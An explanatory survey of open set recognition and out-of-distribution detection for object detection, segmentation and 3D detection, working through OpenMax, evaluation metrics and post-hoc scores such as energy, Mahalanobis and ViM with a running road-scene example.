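# Recognising unknown objects: open set recognition and out-of-distribution detection in object detection, segmentation and 3D detection

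## Known classes, unknown objects and the tasks of machine vision

Open set recognition is the task of sorting inputs into the classes a model learned in training and labelling inputs that belong to none of them "unknown". It matters for any vision model used outside the laboratory, because a training set covers a fixed list of classes and a street, warehouse or harbour will contain objects from other classes.

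A car's camera model might be trained to recognise three known classes: vehicles, people and road surface. An armchair lying in the lane ahead would then be an unknown object. A useful output would indicate that something is there and that it belongs to none of the three classes. Standard models cannot produce this output, and what they return instead depends on the task.

### What the models take in and put out

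Image classification assigns one class label to a whole image. For this scene, a classifier might well return "road surface", which would leave out the armchair. Object detection returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score.

Segmentation works on pixels. *Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) explains the types of segmentation using an old distinction between *things*, which are countable (people, animals, tools), and *stuff*, which is not (grass, sky, road). Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class label but does not distinguish one car from another. Instance segmentation returns a separate mask for each thing, and the masks may overlap. Panoptic segmentation gives every pixel both a class label and an instance number, so segments cannot overlap. Two parked cars get different instance numbers, while the road needs only its class label.

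3D detection usually starts from a point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner (LiDAR) returns, and outputs 3D boxes, each with a position, size, heading and class. *LS-VOS* (2023), a study of outliers in 3D detection, evaluates such boxes both in full 3D and in bird's-eye view (from above).

Ordinary scoring of these tasks can ignore the armchair. Annotators may mark pixels that fit no class as "void", and Kirillov and colleagues leave void pixels out of the panoptic score because it is often impossible to tell an out-of-class pixel from an ambiguous one. A model could then label the armchair as a person, a vehicle or road and get the same score.

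### Logits, softmax and the closed set

Inside a classifier, the last layer computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the region around the armchair produces logits of 3.0 for vehicle, 0.5 for person and 1.0 for road surface. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 1.6 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 82%, 7% and 11%. Subtracting 5 from all three logits leaves them unchanged, so weak evidence for every class can produce the same probabilities as strong evidence for one.

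The probabilities of the known classes sum to one, which leaves no probability for anything else. This is the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to a known class. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) shows a detector with no giraffe class drawing a box around a giraffe and labelling it a horse with a confidence of 0.96. A detector can also miss the armchair entirely and draw no box, which is no better for the car.

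### A new class or a new appearance

Test data can differ from training data in two ways that call for opposite responses. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both with a model trained to recognise dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is an example of covariate shift. Its appearance differs from the training images, but it is still a dog, and the model should label it as one. Changes in weather, lighting, resolution or camera also cause covariate shift. A fox is an example of semantic shift because it belongs to neither class, and the model should decline to label it, however much it looks like a dog.

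With X for the input and Y for the label, covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X), whereas Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, define it as a change in P(Y). But P(Y) also changes when trucks are more common on a road than in the training set, even if no new class appears. The working definition is a simpler one that Yang and colleagues add, in which out-of-distribution (OOD) samples have labels that do not overlap with the training labels and all other samples are in-distribution (ID). This definition does not suit every use, since it may be reasonable for a medical classifier to reject any scan that departs from its training data, whether or not it shows a new disease.

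For street scenes, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) take the same position in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*: a car in a novel colour is not an anomaly, but an object that fits none of the training classes is. They concede that the distinction can be unclear, for example when deciding whether a rickshaw is a car. Their benchmark therefore includes a second task, obstacle segmentation, in which any object on the road counts, known or unknown, so a stopped car counts only in this task while the armchair counts in both.

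Experiments can easily confuse the two shifts. If the known images come from one dataset and the unknown ones from another, the camera, framing and style differ along with the class, and a score may respond to those differences instead. *OpenOOD* (2022) notes this problem in early OOD benchmarks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of it by drawing its unknowns from the same collection as its knowns. It gathers 655 images from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, that belong to none of those classes. No combination of classifier and OOD detector brought the false positive rate below 51% at a true positive rate of 95%. Many of these images closely resemble a known class, so the figure applies to hard cases rather than obvious ones such as an armchair on a road.

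### The neighbouring names

Several research fields study versions of this problem, and their names overlap confusingly. Yang and colleagues sort five of them by asking whether the change is in class or appearance, whether there is one known class or many, whether the model must still tell the known classes apart, and whether it receives all the data at once or is trained before it receives the test data. The table adds three more names that readers often confuse with these five.

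| Name | Task | In the road scene |
|---|---|---|
| Open set recognition | Name the known classes, reject the rest | The car is "vehicle", the armchair "unknown" |
| OOD detection | Reject inputs from outside the training distribution, in practice outside its classes, without harming classification | The same, usually through a score and a threshold |
| Anomaly detection | Flag departures from a defined normal, in class or in surface appearance | Flags the armchair, and perhaps a dented car |
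| Novelty detection | Flag new classes without sorting the known ones | The armchair is "new", and worth keeping for later training |
| Outlier detection | Pick the odd items out of a collection that is already complete | Finds one armchair photo in a folder of car photos |
| Open-vocabulary recognition | Find classes that a user names in text at run time | Finds the armchair if somebody types "armchair" |
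| Open-world learning | Reject unknowns, obtain labels for them, add them to the list | "Unknown" today, "armchair" after retraining |
| Selective classification | Withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong, within the known classes | Gives no label to a badly blurred van |

For classification, Yang and colleagues argue that open set recognition and OOD detection solve the same problem and differ mostly in their conventions. Open set benchmarks usually split one dataset by class, for instance treating six handwritten digits as known and the other four as unknown. OOD benchmarks treat a whole dataset as known, such as the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, and take the unknowns from another, such as photographs of house numbers. Open set work also discourages extra training data, which rules out outlier exposure, the practice of training on examples that stand in for unknowns. Lu, Wang and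 colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead use "open set recognition" only for new classes within the same domain and "OOD detection" for any departure from the training distribution. The term "anomaly segmentation" also has different uses. In a factory it means finding scratches, while on the road it means finding the pixels of unknown objects.

Vision-language models have made these terms even less settled. Models such as OpenAI's CLIP learn from captioned images and score how well an image matches each class name a user supplies. CLIP's training data almost certainly included armchairs, so "outside the training distribution" no longer describes the armchair on the road. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025), a successor to the earlier survey, therefore reports a different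 definition, in which an input is OOD if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. If the list is "vehicle, person, road surface", the armchair is unknown, and adding "armchair" to the list makes it known.

The same survey argues that the boundary between open set recognition and OOD detection has effectively disappeared. It notes that, of the papers using vision-language models that top venues published between 2021 and April 2025, only one was on open set recognition, while dozens were on OOD detection. That difference may only reflect which label is in fashion. The better evidence is that the one open set paper defines its task exactly as the OOD papers do, and that OOD researchers have adopted the old open set benchmarks. Open-vocabulary recognition remains separate because it requires someone to know the name of the missing class.

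The merger also concerns whole images. Miyai and colleagues note that OOD detection with these models does not involve localisation. The two names still refer to different tasks when objects have to be found as well as judged. In *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), OOD object detection means judging the boxes a detector has already drawn, while open-set object detection means locating the unknown objects too.

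### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision

Most methods compute an OOD score for each item (an image, a box, a pixel or a laser point) and compare it with a threshold. Researchers evaluate these scores with three measures, and a small example shows how they differ.

Suppose a model scores 20 known and 4 unknown objects, with higher scores meaning "more likely unknown". From highest score to lowest, the order is one unknown, one known, two unknowns, eleven knowns, the fourth unknown (the armchair), and eight knowns. The armchair ranks low because it looks rather like a vehicle.

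AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unknown item ranks above a randomly chosen known one. The 4 unknowns and 20 knowns form 4 × 20 = 80 pairs. The first unknown outranks all 20 knowns, the next two outrank 19 each and the armchair outranks 8, which makes 66 correct pairs, or 82.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that finds 95% of the positives, so its value depends on which class counts as positive. If the knowns are positive, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20. It then rejects the one known near the top and three of the four unknowns, but accepts the armchair as known, so FPR95 is 25%. If the unknowns are positive, finding 95% of the four means finding all four. The threshold must then drop as far as the armchair, which also flags 12 of the 20 knowns, so FPR95 is 60%,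 although the model and its scores are the same.

Average precision (AP) summarises the trade-off between precision, the share of flagged items that are positive, and recall, the share of positives that are flagged. With unknowns as positives, precision at each successive unknown is 1/1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/16, and the mean of these values, the AP, is 66.7%. To make unknowns rarer, the last column of the table replaces each known object with ten that score almost the same.

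| Measure | Positive class | 20 known, 4 unknown | 200 known, 4 unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | either | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| FPR95 | known | 25% | 25% |
| FPR95 | unknown | 60% | 60% |
| AP | unknown | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| AP | known | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Only AP responds to rarity, and it responds in opposite directions depending on the positive class. On real roads the imbalance is far worse than in the example. In the obstacle dataset of Chan and colleagues, obstacles cover 0.12% of all pixels and free road 39.08%. A method that found 95% of the obstacle pixels while flagging just 1% of the road would still produce more than three false pixels for every true one. This is why they treat the area under the precision-recall curve, which AP approximates, as their main pixel measure. (Detection papers also use AP, or its mean over classes, mAP, for something else: how well a detector finds its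 *known* classes.)

For FPR95, detection papers usually count known objects as positive. *VOS* (2022), which set the standard benchmark for OOD object detection, does this, and Lee and colleagues follow it. Segmentation papers usually count anomalies as positive, as Chan and colleagues do. Image classification has no settled convention. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found unacknowledged switches between the two versions among papers that cite one another. They propose writing FPR95 with a subscript, ID or OOD, to show which class is positive.

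A detection FPR95 of 25% therefore means that the system accepts a quarter of the boxed unknown objects as known when it wrongly rejects 5% of the known ones. In segmentation, the same figure means that the system flags a quarter of the normal pixels as anomalous when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones. The detection figure is a miss rate and the segmentation figure is a false alarm rate, and neither can be calculated from the other. An engineer can set the detection threshold using known objects alone, but setting the segmentation threshold requires labelled examples of the unknown.

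Another limitation of AUROC and FPR95 for boxes is that they cover only objects that received a score. If the detector draws no box round the armchair, neither metric includes it.

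## How a classifier learns to answer "unknown"

Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, so a classifier needs an extra rule to reject unknown inputs. The rule has to work on classes with no training examples. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first formalised this problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition*.

### Open space risk

A classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space. Scheirer and colleagues worked with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a plane. If dogs lie on one side of the plane and frogs and birds on the other, the classifier labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", including a raccoon that lies far from every dog in the training set.

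They call the region far from the known data *open space* and define *open space risk*, for a single class, as a ratio:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_{O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here f(x) is 1 where the classifier accepts the point x as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space that the classifier accepts, and S_O is a large ball containing both O and the training examples of the class. The ratio is the share of the accepted volume that lies far from training data.

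Suppose there is only one feature, and the training vehicles have values spread between 4 and 6. Let "far" mean more than 1 outside that range, and let the whole space run from 0 to 20. A classifier that accepts everything above 3 as a vehicle accepts a length of 17, of which 13 is open space, so its risk is 13/17, or 76%. An upper limit at 8 cuts the accepted length to 5 and the open part to 1, and the risk falls to 20%. Both classifiers get every training vehicle right, so training error gives no reason to prefer the second. The objective that Scheirer and colleagues propose does, because it adds the two kinds of risk:

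$$\arg\min_f \; \big\{ R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f) \big\}$$

R_E is the empirical risk, the error on the training data, and λ_r sets its weight. Without R_E, a classifier could reach zero open space risk by accepting only a tiny region around one vehicle and rejecting all other vehicles.

Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, list three errors that an open set system can make: accepting an unknown input as known, rejecting a known input, and assigning a known input to the wrong known class. Training data can reveal the last two but not the first, because they contain no unknown classes. Open space risk accounts for the first error by assuming that there is no good basis for any label far from the training data. The penalty therefore grows with the volume of that distant space that the classifier assigns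 to known classes.

The definition does not specify how to measure distance or in which space, as Bendale and Boult (2015) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. It also covers only unknown objects that lie far away. If the armchair's features land among those of the vehicles, the armchair is not in open space, so a classifier with an open space risk of zero can still call it a vehicle.

### Why softmax claims the whole space

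The last layer of a neural network usually computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. For any two classes, a plane separates the features where one has the higher logit from those where the other does. With K classes, these planes divide the whole feature space into regions, one for each class that can have the highest logit, and some of these regions extend infinitely.

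Confidence can even grow with distance from the origin. The armchair's logits of 3.0, 0.5 and 1.0 gave "vehicle" 82%. If the constants are zero, a point three times as far away in the same direction has logits of 9.0, 1.5 and 3.0, and "vehicle" gets 99.7%, even though the point may be nowhere near a training vehicle.

An obvious fix is to reject any input whose highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. With two classes, a threshold of 90% rejects inputs whose logits differ by less than ln 9, or about 2.2. These inputs lie in a strip along the border between the classes, and the classifier still accepts inputs far from the border on either side. Bendale and Boult therefore describe thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. Their evidence includes "fooling images", patterns that are meaningless to a person but that a network assigns to a class with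 near certainty. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult and colleagues (2019) also consider training an additional "background" class insufficient for handling unknown inputs.

Thresholding helps in practice, since some unknown images produce low probabilities. But Bendale and Boult found it relatively weak in their experiments, and set out to replace the softmax layer.

### OpenMax, step by step

Their replacement, OpenMax, works on a network already trained in the ordinary way. It compares the whole pattern of logits with the pattern typical of each class. For example, a photo of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks and for whales as well as for hammerheads, but not the logit for baseballs. A fooling image may have a high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern.

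1. For each class, average the logits of the training images that the network classifies correctly. The result is the class's mean activation vector.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to the mean, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances. (The Weibull is a curve from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values.) Each class gets its own curve, because some classes are more spread out than others.
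3. For a new input, take the α classes with the highest logits. Measure the distance from the input's logits to the mean of each of these classes, and read off from the class's curve a value wᵢ between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that the input is too far out to be a likely member.
4. Multiply each of these logits by a weight ωᵢ, which is lower the farther out the input lies.
5. Add up everything that step 4 removed and make it the logit of a new class, "unknown". Apply softmax to the enlarged list, and reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold.

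On ImageNet, Bendale and Boult revised the scores of the top 10 classes and fitted each curve to 20 distances. According to the notes to their released code, the network correctly classified 1,224 of the 1,300 training images in one class, and only the 20 farthest of those 1,224 determined the curve.

The weight in step 4 is

$$\omega_i = 1 - r_i\, w_i, \qquad w_i = 1 - e^{-\left(\frac{d_i-\tau_i}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}}$$

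where dᵢ is the distance, and τᵢ, λᵢ and κᵢ are the shift, scale and shape of the fitted curve. The factor rᵢ shrinks with the rank i of the class, so that the leading class takes the largest correction. The paper sets it to (α − i)/α.

Suppose the armchair, seen from another angle, has logits of 6 for vehicle, 2 for person and 1 for road surface. With α = 3, the rank factors are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the curves give 0.9 for vehicle and 0.3 for person, the weights are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.

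| | Vehicle | Person | Road surface | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 6 | 2 | 1 | none |
| Softmax probability | 98% | 2% | 1% | none |
| Weight | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1 | none |
| Revised logit | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| OpenMax probability | 17% | 9% | 4% | 69% |

The vehicle logit loses 3.6 and the person logit loses 0.2, and the combined 3.8 is added to the "unknown" logit. The logits still add up to 9, but the probability of "vehicle" drops from 98% to 17% and the classifier rejects the armchair.

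Implementing OpenMax from the formula printed in the paper gives a different result. The formula has the exponential term alone where wᵢ should be. That term equals 1 − wᵢ and shrinks with distance, so an input far from a class would keep nearly all of its logit. In the example, the vehicle weight would be 0.93, and "vehicle" would stay at about 97%. The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, because the paper's text specifies the Weibull cumulative probability, which is wᵢ, and the released code multiplies each logit by 1 − rᵢwᵢ, as above. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) also describes the correction as the Weibull probability of the distance. Sfeila (2024), in the notes to *MeROS*, a software package based on OpenMax, reports apparent errors in the published algorithm and reasons that an input far from a class should lose more of its activation.

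### What OpenMax gains and where it fails

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network with about 57% accuracy on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 categories that the 2012 edition of ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a modest gain equal to 4.3% of the test set. OpenMax did especially well on the fooling images, which made up half of the images to be rejected, but a camera on a road is unlikely to record many of them.

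The method provably limits open space risk, measured in the space of logits. But the proof concerns inputs far from the known classes, so it does not cover near unknowns. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that their system will probably not reject an unknown class that is a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another species of shark.

Relying on distance can also cause the opposite error, where the system rejects an object from a known class. Erlygin and colleagues describe known inputs so corrupted that their features end up far from every known class, and the system confidently rejects them. This could happen to an image of a badly blurred van.

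The answer also depends partly on the zero point of the logits, which ordinary training with softmax does not fix. Subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. It also leaves plain Euclidean distances unchanged, because the class means shift by the same amount, although it does change the mixture of Euclidean and cosine distance in Bendale and Boult's main tests. Even with Euclidean distances, the subtraction changes the amount transferred to "unknown". If 6 is subtracted from every logit in the example and the weights stay the same, "vehicle" wins with 59% against 39% for "unknown".

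*MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) models the activations directly, without class means or distances, and reports better results than OpenMax. But by then researchers had begun to question whether open set recognition needed specialised methods at all.

### Is a better classifier enough?

Most papers on open set recognition compared their method with the maximum softmax probability and reported beating it comfortably. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how well that baseline would do with a properly trained classifier.

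They first trained the baseline and two versions of ARPL, a leading method that learns for each class a point representing everything the class is not. All three used the same small network and the usual benchmarks, which are collections of digits, house numbers and small photographs with some classes left out of training. Accuracy on the known classes and AUROC on the unknown ones rose together, with a correlation of 0.95.

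The second experiment used larger networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The unknowns came from two sets of 1,000 other categories, a "hard" set close in meaning to the known classes and an "easy" set farther away. Across different families of network, the correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included categories from the "unknown" sets.

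Vaze and colleagues then improved the baseline with longer training, stronger image augmentation and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full certainty). They also replaced the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit. The improved baseline beat the best published results on four of six benchmarks. ARPL also improved when they gave it the same training, and the remaining difference between the two was negligible. This is good evidence that much of the reported progress came from comparisons with a poorly trained baseline.

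Their explanation for the correlation is less secure. It is that more accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, so low confidence from them should be a better sign that something is wrong. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. But this definition concerns only inputs from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier could still be 99% sure that every armchair is a vehicle.

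In practice, too, detecting unknowns depends on more than accuracy on the known classes. *Revealing the Two Sides of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports a method that maintains this accuracy while achieving an AUROC one to two points above that of Vaze and colleagues. The margin is small, but we would not expect it if accuracy were all that mattered.

That comparison used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Vaze and colleagues built from datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft variants, together with ImageNet. Earlier work had described the difficulty of a test by its *openness*, a formula from Scheirer and colleagues:

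$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

If a classifier must recognise six classes, is trained on those six, and is tested on ten, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. The formula depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like, so the easy and hard ImageNet sets have the same openness. Vaze and colleagues found that the choice of unknown classes affected performance much more than openness did.

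### Near unknowns accepted with confidence

AUROC averages over all unknown inputs, so a good score can hide the errors that a system is least likely to catch. If a person reviews only the low-confidence cases, nobody checks an unknown object labelled "vehicle" with 99% confidence. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, take the unknown inputs to which the classifier gives at least 90% confidence and measure the share that the system accepts as known. On the bird benchmark, a maximum-softmax rule accepted 16% of all unknowns but 44% of those high-confidence unknowns.

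Using a stronger encoder, the part of a network that computes the features, did not solve this problem. Tests on the aircraft benchmark compared ResNet50, a network from 2015, with DINOv2, a much stronger one that learned from unlabelled images. With DINOv2, the system accepted and correctly named 50% of known aircraft, up from 10%, but it also accepted 87% of confident unknowns, up from 48%. With an energy score, which combines all the logits into one number, the share of confident unknowns accepted rose from 93% to 98%.

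This does not overturn the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. A better encoder can rank unknowns below knowns more often overall and still make worse mistakes on the few that closely resemble a known class. The comparison is also narrow, because it covers one dataset, uses default thresholds that may reject different shares of knowns, and starts from a system that named only a tenth of the known aircraft correctly. The set of "confident unknowns" also changes with the encoder. For maximum softmax, the measure is partly circular, since any threshold at or below 90% would accept every confident unknown by definition. The result does show that higher accuracy cannot be relied on to remove confident errors.

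The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, EGUR-A, leaves the encoder and classifier unchanged and tests whether the predicted class has enough evidence to accept the input. If the prediction is "vehicle", there are four checks:

- **Support:** the input must lie close enough to training vehicles, by a limit set for that class.
- **Uniqueness:** it must lie clearly closer to them than to the training examples of any other class.
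- **Local consistency:** enough of its nearest neighbours in the training set must be vehicles.
- **Prototype advantage:** it must be closer to the average vehicle than to the average member of the next-best class.

Each check gives a strength between 0 and 1, and the local risk is 1 minus the lowest strength. Strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 give a risk of 0.8, whereas in an average the three high strengths would offset the low one. EGUR-A combines this local risk with a global risk, which measures how far the features deviate from the directions in which known training data vary. It uses only known data to set the balance between the two risks and the final threshold.

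OpenMax had already compared inputs with individual classes, but only by their distance to each class's mean. Chen and colleagues compared EGUR-A with maximum softmax and with ViM, a score that also uses global evidence. They set the three thresholds to reject the same share of known inputs.

| Benchmark | Known inputs rejected | Confident unknowns accepted: softmax / ViM / EGUR-A | All unknowns accepted: softmax / ViM / EGUR-A |
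|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26% / 25% / 20% | 10% / 13% / 12% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 33% / 10% / 7% | 12% / 8% / 9% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 24% | 85% / 36% / 34% | 24% / 12% / 13% |

EGUR-A accepts the fewest confident unknowns on all three benchmarks, though its lead over ViM is small on two of them. On each benchmark, one of the simpler scores accepts fewer unknowns overall. Keeping confident unknowns out also means rejecting many known inputs, and a system that rejects 70% of the aircraft it was trained to recognise would be of little use in most settings. A looser threshold would accept more known inputs but also more confident unknowns.

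Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, address the same overlap between classes by adding random noise to a network's weights and measuring how much its predictions change. In their tests, this separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes were distinct, but much less well when they overlapped. They therefore add two more classifiers, trained partly on the test inputs that the first stage flagged as unknown. They also tune the system on samples of the unknown classes, which a deployed classifier would not have. Their data come from industrial control systems, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

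EGUR-A needs no unknown samples, but it can only work with the features the encoder supplies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot separate an unknown class from a known one if their features completely overlap. They suggest training the encoder itself on examples that resemble the known classes without belonging to them.

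## Scores that separate known from unknown inputs

EGUR-A runs several checks on each input, but most methods rely on a single OOD score. The score is usually post-hoc, meaning it is computed from a trained classifier without changing the classifier. The common scores differ mainly in whether they use the classifier's features, logits or probabilities.

### Probabilities and logits

With signs chosen so that a higher value means "more likely unknown", the three simplest scores are maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy:

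$$S_{\text{softmax}}=-\max_k p_k,\qquad S_{\text{logit}}=-\max_k z_k,\qquad E=-\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Maximum softmax probability is the usual baseline. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that it can separate known from unknown inputs even though it is a poor measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. But thresholding depends only on how the scores rank, and real digits usually received even higher confidence, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 90%.

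ODIN tries to improve this ranking by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input image before scoring it. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, point out that ODIN's settings were tailored to each source of unknown inputs, which is impossible when those sources are not known in advance.

The three scores can rank the same inputs very differently. Suppose a car produces logits of 8, 2 and 1 for vehicle, person and road surface, the armchair produces 3, −3 and −4, and a dim shape in fog produces 7.5 for all three classes.

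| | Car | Armchair | Shape in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 8, 2, 1 | 3, −3, −4 | 7.5, 7.5, 7.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 99.7% | 99.7% | 33.3% |
| Maximum logit | 8 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Energy | −8.003 | −3.003 | −8.599 |

The armchair's logits are the car's minus 5, and softmax cancels any amount that all the logits share. No threshold on the softmax probability can separate the car from the armchair, whereas a threshold of 5 on the maximum logit does so easily. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, express the relationship as an identity:

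$$\ln \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k + E$$

For the car this is 8 − 8.003, and for the armchair 3 − 3.003, so both equal −0.003. The two objects differ only in the overall level of their logits, which the subtraction removes.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a test image from that dataset a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were further apart, at −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unknown images, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the share of unknowns accepted from 51% to 33% when the threshold accepted 95% of knowns. AUROC, which measures the ranking across all thresholds, rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell by three points on images of textures.

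### When the size of the logits misleads

The level of the logits is useful only if known objects produce larger logits than unknown objects, which they often do. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, found that known images tend to have longer feature vectors than unknown images, and longer feature vectors generally produce larger logits.

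Liu and colleagues argue that energy, unlike softmax confidence, is aligned with how probable an input is under the training distribution. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes the energy but not the training loss. An engineer therefore has to check whether energy tracks that probability in each network.

Features far from the origin can also inflate the logits, as in the earlier armchair example, making an unknown object look known under both maximum logit and energy. Energy has another weakness because it adds up the evidence for all classes. The shape in fog therefore has a lower energy than the car and looks more like a known object, although the classifier cannot tell which class it belongs to. With 1,000 equal logits, this summing would lower the energy by ln 1,000, or 6.9.

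Which score works better also depends on how the network was trained. Mixup, a common technique, trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. When Wang, Vaze and Han added it, the average AUROC of energy on six OOD datasets fell from 94.5% to 83.5%, while that of softmax fell only from 93.4% to 87.8%, making softmax the better score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports even larger reversals among public ImageNet models. With thresholds set to accept 95% of knowns, energy accepted 96% of unknowns on a ResNet50 and softmax accepted 72%. On a ConvNeXtV2 pretrained on a larger image collection, energy accepted 27% and softmax 37%.

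Lu and colleagues describe another approach, LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training so that the network cannot lower its loss merely by scaling up all its logits.

### Distances between features

Features hold information that the logits lose. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, relative to the normal spread of the data:

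$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Here φ(x) is the feature vector just before the last layer, μ_c is the mean for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features vary in each direction around their class means. Suppose that, among vehicles, a feature related to colour has a variance of 4 and one related to shape has a variance of 0.25. An object 2 units from the vehicle mean in colour scores 2²/4 = 1, while one 2 units away in shape scores 2²/0.25 = 16, even though both are the same plain distance from the mean.

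The Mahalanobis formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Müller and Hein tested this on SwinV2-B, an accurate image network, and found that the lengths of its feature vectors varied much more than the assumption allows, both within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors received low scores, which mark an input as known, whether they were known or not. This explains why the score accepts plain black or single-colour images, which activate the network weakly and so have short feature vectors. Maximum logit, in contrast, treats a short feature vector as evidence of an unknown object.

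Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score. On NINCO, a set of unknown images that people had checked for stray known objects, this reduced the share of unknowns that SwinV2-B accepted from 58% to 31%. It also reduced the network's failures on 17 simple tests with noise and other synthetic images from 10 to none. Normalisation helped on 41 of the 44 ImageNet models in the study. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths already fit the Gaussian assumption, so there was little to correct.

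Nearest-neighbour scoring drops the Gaussian assumption altogether. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) also scales each feature vector to length one, giving z(x), and uses the distance to the k-th closest training example:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert z(x)-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The features of a class can then form any shape, including several separate clusters. However, the system must store training features and search them for every input. The score also treats all directions in feature space equally, so large, irrelevant differences in colour can hide a small but important difference in shape.

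### ViM: adding the features to the logits

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) addresses the information missing from scores that use only logits or only features. The last layer turns a long feature vector into one logit per class, and some changes to the features don't affect any logit. An object can therefore have unusual features and still produce the logits of an ordinary car. Scores that use only the overall pattern of features don't capture which class the object resembles.

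ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the two. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and measures how much of a new feature vector lies outside them. The length of this leftover part is the residual r(x). ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α to make a "virtual logit" for an unknown class, then applies softmax to the enlarged list:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)}+\sum_{k}e^{z_k}}$$

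The constant α scales the virtual logit so that its average on training images equals their average maximum logit. The sum α r(x) + E ranks inputs in the same order as the ViM score, so ViM is in effect energy plus a penalty for unusual features.

Suppose α is 4, and the car and an unknown object both have logits of 8, 2 and 1. If the car's residual is 2, its virtual logit is 8 and its ViM score is about 50%. If the unknown object's residual is 3, its virtual logit is 12 and its score is 98%. None of the three logit scores could separate them, because their logits are identical. α scales the residuals so that typical known objects score around 50%, so the threshold has to be higher than that, and the car's score does not mean it has an even chance of being unknown.

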